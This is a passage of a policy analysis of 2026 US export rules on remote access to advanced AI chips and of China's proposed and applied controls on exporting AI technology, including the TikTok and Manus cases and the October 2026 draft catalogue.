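BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this odd statement from an agency about its own regulation as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back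 to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule's authorship probably makes no legal difference, but Commerce may be slow to enforce the rule if it did not want it.

### How section 744.24 works

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the government's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum for a group of chips. The provision applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

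Suppose an operator in Osaka orders 1,000 H100s and plans to rent 500 to a company from Shenzhen and 300 to one from Beijing. Neither tenant would exceed the limit alone, but the rule counts their chips together. Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so the 800 chips come to about 12.7 million, and Nvidia or the server maker needs a licence. BIS says it will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

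The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads, even if their only connection is digital. The operator therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings that work as one system. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight points out that a tenant from outside the listed countries counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

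BIS expects a chip seller to check its customers' customers by obtaining the data centre's own screening records, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The design is sensible because American officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Osaka, but an operator that wants more chips has to satisfy its supplier. A front company could still pass the screening if its nominal owner cooperated.

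The duty also continues after the chips are delivered. If the Osaka operator fills its building with Japanese tenants and replaces them with Chinese ones a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned data centres are not exempt.

One exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. It applies only if the chips do nothing else and the arrangement is reported to BIS. The exception spares companies with no interest in training frontier models, but the same chips can also train those models, and a report filed in advance won't show what a tenant later runs on them.

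Data centres that already supplied "significant" computing power to the listed companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. The rule also doesn't explain what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the deadline passes. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises companies to raise this gap in their comments.

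### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Their addition brings the number of destinations subject to such a requirement to about 45.

Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the product, the quantity, its TPP and the parties' ultimate parents. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. Section 744.24 still limits what the American company can rent to Chinese customers. Over time this exemption may shift the region's data centres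 towards American owners, who are easier for BIS to punish.

A Chinese company could also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. The rule makes this harder by restricting which designers such factories can serve without a licence. Holland & Knight warn that designers from Israel, an American partner, can't qualify for one of the two categories of trusted designer and may face immediate disruption.

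### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Newer chips have a higher TPP, and 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

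At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁷ at 40 percent utilisation. At the lower rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10.6 years. Smaller jobs are practical. The table uses the earlier estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Job | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distil into a 32-billion-parameter model, using 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 43 minutes |
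| Fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens | 6.2 × 10²² | 2.4 days |
| Train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | 5 weeks |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| Complete a run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

These are minimum times, because a real project also uses chips for failed experiments, generating examples and testing. The 26 billion tokens in the second row match the earlier estimate of what MiniMax allegedly collected from Claude. Even so, a company that already has a good open-weight model could train it on that material within a week without needing a licence.

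DeepSeek's V3 could have been trained under the threshold. In December 2024 the company reported training it in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 760 of them would have finished the training in about five months. V3 was the base for R1, whose release alarmed officials in Washington.

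The threshold will also weaken if BIS does not change it. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, training that takes 10.6 years on the permitted chips today would take three and a half years with next year's methods, 14 months with those of the year after, and under five months a year later. A Chinese developer limited to rented chips below the threshold would then be about three years behind, a long but temporary delay.

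A developer could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of ten unconnected data centres. The sites would probably count as linked if the developer trained one model across all ten. But it could run a different experiment at each site, or use them all to generate training examples, and reserve its own chips in China for the main training run.

### BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, reports that the 2009 and 2014 BIS opinions that cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic also put rented computing capacity outside the regulations. They did so because the provider isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS urged Congress to grant it power over such services in the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the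 bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. That request makes it awkward that BIS has since acted without the new power.

The government can reply that section 744.24 controls the chips, not the service. The statute covers exports and changes of use within a foreign country, and BIS has long asked what foreign buyers plan to do with American equipment. This argument is strong for new shipments, and it gives the chip rule a firmer basis than the June order on access to Anthropic's hosted models had. It is weaker for chips that have been in a data centre for years, and weakest for the 90-day demand. An operator that served Chinese tenants before the rule and still serves them has not moved the chips or changed their use. WilmerHale could not find the prohibition that the required licence would lift.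 Most operators will probably apply anyway, because they expect to need more American chips.

BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023 its rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this wording always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. Those assertions are hard to reconcile with the 2009 advice. Nvidia may have expected the claim. Earlier in November it told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote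 access*.

### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

Some of the best evidence that the controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. He told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money. The boom in renting computing power in Southeast Asia suggests that other Chinese companies also could not get as much as they wanted at home.

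Chinese developers could also rent computing power offshore. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy 300,000 chips, about nine times as many as a three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Megaspeed presumably had other customers, and nobody has published a count of the chips Chinese developers used, but if the figure is roughly right, offshore rental was a very large gap in the controls.

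Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300s, which no Chinese company could lawfully buy, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Smuggled chips are less useful than the same number bought openly because they arrive in small batches and without the manufacturer's support.

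China's own chips are improving, but supply has been short. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's output has presumably grown since. The controls help Huawei find customers, because developers that can't buy from Nvidia need another supplier. The restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment are supposed to keep Huawei from meeting that demand.

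The case for the controls is that they can hold back a rival even if some chips get through. A developer that depends on smugglers and middlemen gets fewer chips, gets them later and pays more. It also needs chips after training, because a model that reasons at length or works for hours as an agent uses a lot of computing power for every customer. China could match an American model but lack the chips to run it for many people or to run the experiments that lead to the next one. On this view, the November rule closes the largest remaining gap. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as ending loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

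DeepSeek's example lends some support to Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. The company published the methods that made V3 cheap, so every other laboratory can now use them. The controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to finance Huawei, and Malaysia and Brazil a reason to want a supplier that Washington can't regulate. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised unspecified countermeasures.

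American policy is too inconsistent to test either argument fairly. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it is well within the range that BIS will consider for sale to China. A Chinese company that wants 800 H200s can apply to buy them for a data center in Beijing, or a supplier can apply to ship them to a data center in Osaka that would rent them to the company. BIS will review both applications case by case. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

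The controls have probably slowed the largest Chinese training runs, though nobody has measured the effect well. They have affected smaller models and distillation much less, because these do not need tens of thousands of chips.

### Chips that never leave the country

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to chips installed in the United States. National Law Review points out that this is true even if a Chinese company rents them. Congress or BIS could presumably deal with such rentals if they became common.

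An American company that wants to train its own version of a rival's model could buy 32,000 H100s and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months without filing any export paperwork. The chips would cost about $1.3 billion at $40,000 each. Renting the same number for three months would cost about $140 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour per chip. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the same sum will buy a more capable model each year as training methods improve.

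## China's own controls on AI technology leaving the country

Chinese technology-export law, like the American rules, applies mainly to transfers abroad, so a company in Shanghai can train a copy of a rival's model without export paperwork. China has proposed export controls on model weights and training methods that go further than anything the United States now enforces. It has also blocked the sale of an AI company that had already left the country.

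### Two systems of control

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and nuclear goods, dual-use items (civilian products with military uses) and the related technology. It applies when a Chinese citizen or company supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, which resembles the American deemed-export rule. It can also bind people abroad. In April 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) barred exports of dual-use items to seven European entities, including the gunmaker FN Herstal, and said that foreign companies could not supply them with Chinese dual-use items either (MOFCOM, 2026).

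Most of the measures on AI belong to an older system, the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and technology-trade regulations, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that neither is part of the dual-use regime. MOFCOM writes the catalogue with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Nobody may export a prohibited technology. Exporting a restricted one requires a licence, which exporters apply for through provincial commerce departments. For any other technology, the exporter only has to register the contract.

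An export in this system is a transfer of technology from China to another country through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Selling a patent counts, and so does licensing know-how to a foreign factory.

The ministries first published the catalogue in 2001 and had revised it four times by July 2025. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says recent additions were mostly methods for processing rare earths and for making magnets and battery materials, on which the rest of the world depends. AI is an odd addition because the best American models are still ahead of Chinese ones on most measures.

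### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business. Much of the business's value lay in the algorithm that chooses which video each user sees next. On 28 August, while buyers were bidding, the two ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in twelve years, restricting the export of technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The revision followed Trump's threat to ban the app (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). ByteDance now needed a licence to include the algorithm in a sale, and in September it applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for one.

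No sale took place, partly because of the listing. American courts also blocked Trump's ban before it took effect, and President Biden later withdrew it, which left ByteDance under much less pressure to sell. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a sale. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture with mostly American investors and licensed it the algorithm while keeping ownership. Such a licence is still a technology export under Chinese law, so Beijing could have refused it. The listing gave China a say in a sale that the United States had ordered, and it probably helped ByteDance keep the algorithm.

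### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as research with little supervision. Chinese developers founded the company and later moved it to Singapore. Its early versions ran on other companies' models, including Claude, so a buyer would mainly have acquired its engineering and staff. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

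MOFCOM opened an inquiry in January. According to Quartz (2026), the central question was whether incorporating in Singapore, a practice critics call "Singapore washing", had put the deal beyond Beijing's reach.

On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the one-line statement did not name Meta or give reasons. Because the statement came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, the law firm O'Melveny infers that officials relied on the investment-review measures in force since 2021. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also attributes the decision to the laws on investment review. Beijing therefore used investment law to stop the deal, though its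 concern was evidently about technology leaving the country. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer in Beijing, calls the decision probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI.

Investment review normally covers foreign investment in China, but Manus was legally a Singapore company. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project", apparently to include the Chinese business behind the legal entity. According to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, Beijing based its claim to jurisdiction on the company's remaining ties to China through its founders, the origins of its technology, its data or its institutional knowledge. Many start-ups that Chinese engineers have moved abroad have similar ties.

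Meta prepared to comply, and by October ChinaTalk was describing the deal as reversed. Reversing a purchase returns the shares, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned if they had studied Manus's code in the four months after the announcement.

### Limits on travel

Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, have been unable to leave China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The NDRC's order did not mention travel, and no government notice of the ban is publicly known. Chinese law lets central government departments impose exit bans on national-security grounds, and officials rarely announce them.

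The evidence of wider limits is weaker. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. This advice is not an exit ban, and Beijing has published no general rule that stops AI researchers from traveling abroad.

Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese agencies also privately told Moonshot and StepFun, another model developer, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits. These reports are plausible given the Manus case, but no published order supports them.

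A travel ban can keep engineers' knowledge in the country, which is hard to do with an export licence. It also gives engineers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough for officials to notice.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The public had until 15 November to comment. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

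The most important entry would require a licence to export the core technology of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain respects. "Core technology" includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and methods for making training more efficient. A Chinese engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign laboratory might therefore need a licence even if no weights left the country.

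The first test is the one the Diffusion Rule used. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, says that no released Chinese model met it as of 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

The two tests give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each token (word fragment). Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion), about an eighth of the first threshold, but the model exactly meets the second. A developer could avoid the second test by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is harder to avoid, since it covers usage, safety and training efficiency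 as well as performance, and the draft names no organisation to do the ranking.

Some of the prohibitions depend on a model's purpose or training data. China would ban exports of certain AI tools for generating malicious code and of agents for sensitive government systems. It would also ban exporting models trained on "core data", its most protected class of information. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1 percent important data, if the developer meets several other conditions. If officials measure that share in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would be 30 billion tokens of important data.

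MOFCOM answered questions about how the rules would treat different ways of selling a model, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces its answers in full. The table applies them to a model in the restricted class.

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They download weights that are already public | No control |
| The developer publishes new weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
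| They use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |
| A light version runs on their own devices | No control |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first with MOFCOM until the ministries finish the revision. Registration covers sales of technology, licences for its use abroad, and changes that put technology in China under foreign control. ChinaTalk says this last category effectively writes the Manus case into export law, and that moving a company's headquarters would no longer help it avoid the controls. That is probably right for technology still in China when a foreign buyer appears,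 but less clear for a company whose founders moved everything to Singapore years earlier, although that move might itself have been an export.

### Will Beijing close its open models?

Beijing has reportedly considered blocking open-weight releases but is not known to have blocked one. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a ban on public release. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the talks covered foreign users' downloads of model weights.

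Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open-source AI. In the same speech he called for laws and monitoring to keep the technology secure.

China gains a good deal from giving models away. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models partly make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Foreign users who download a model also supply their own chips, which helps Chinese laboratories that are short of hardware. Giving models away also has a diplomatic benefit. In July, 29 countries founded an AI cooperation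 organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, and MOFCOM has promised the organisation's members easier access to Chinese technology.

But a published model also helps foreign competitors, and someone could use it to attack Chinese networks. MOFCOM cites the risk of attacks on infrastructure and defence systems as a reason for the new controls. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, puts more weight on stopping core technology from leaving the country now that China exports technology as well as importing it.

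Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards three tiers, in which developers publish basic models freely, officials review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models stay in China. The October draft fits this fairly well. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw it as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. MOFCOM says new open-source releases would receive automatic licences, so developers could publish almost as soon as they had filed. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster, said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster had a strong incentive to sound reassuring, but both companies did complete the process within a week.

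Even an automatic licence requires the developer to notify officials before a release. American officials have no right to such notice. Once Chinese developers file routinely, MOFCOM could start refusing some releases by changing the licence's terms.

Officials are most likely to refuse permission for technologies in the prohibited class. Akin says automatic licences may be available only for restricted technologies. If officials decided that a general-purpose model met the thresholds for generating malicious code, its developer could lose the right to publish it, although the drafters may have had specialised hacking tools in mind. Technology for finding software flaws is restricted, not prohibited, so an open release of it might still get an automatic licence.

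The draft also gives companies a reason to keep their weights private, because selling access over the internet needs no licence. Until the rules are final, though, companies have a reason to publish, because weights released now will fall outside the controls. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the threshold, so the rules will matter more each year.

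Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and that open releases have continued. A general ban still looks unlikely while Chinese companies need foreign users and lack the chips to serve them all. Beijing is more likely to hold back particular models, starting with those that are good at hacking.

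### Compared with the American controls

The United States mostly restricts the chips that Chinese developers need, whereas China's draft restricts what its developers have made. The American order of June 2026 required a licence for foreigners to use two models over the internet, but MOFCOM says such use is not a technology export. Chinese export law would therefore not stop an American company from distilling a Chinese model through an ordinary account. China's draft does cover unpublished training methods, for which the United States seems to have no general licence requirement.

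China was more open about its draft than the United States was about the June order. MOFCOM published the entries, invited comments for a month and answered questions about common business models. The June letter to Anthropic never appeared in the Federal Register, as National Law Review points out, and the November chip rule took effect before anyone could comment. In individual cases, Beijing is at least as secretive as Washington. The NDRC gave Meta a one-sentence statement, and if the reports are accurate, Moonshot and StepFun received unpublished instructions.

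Companies have much less chance of challenging a decision in China than in the United States. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes security-review decisions final, so Meta and Manus could not challenge theirs in a Chinese court. The technology-export regulations let a company sue if officials refuse it a licence, but a Chinese AI developer is unlikely to do so lightly because it depends on the government for many other permissions. An American developer can sue more easily, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon showed.
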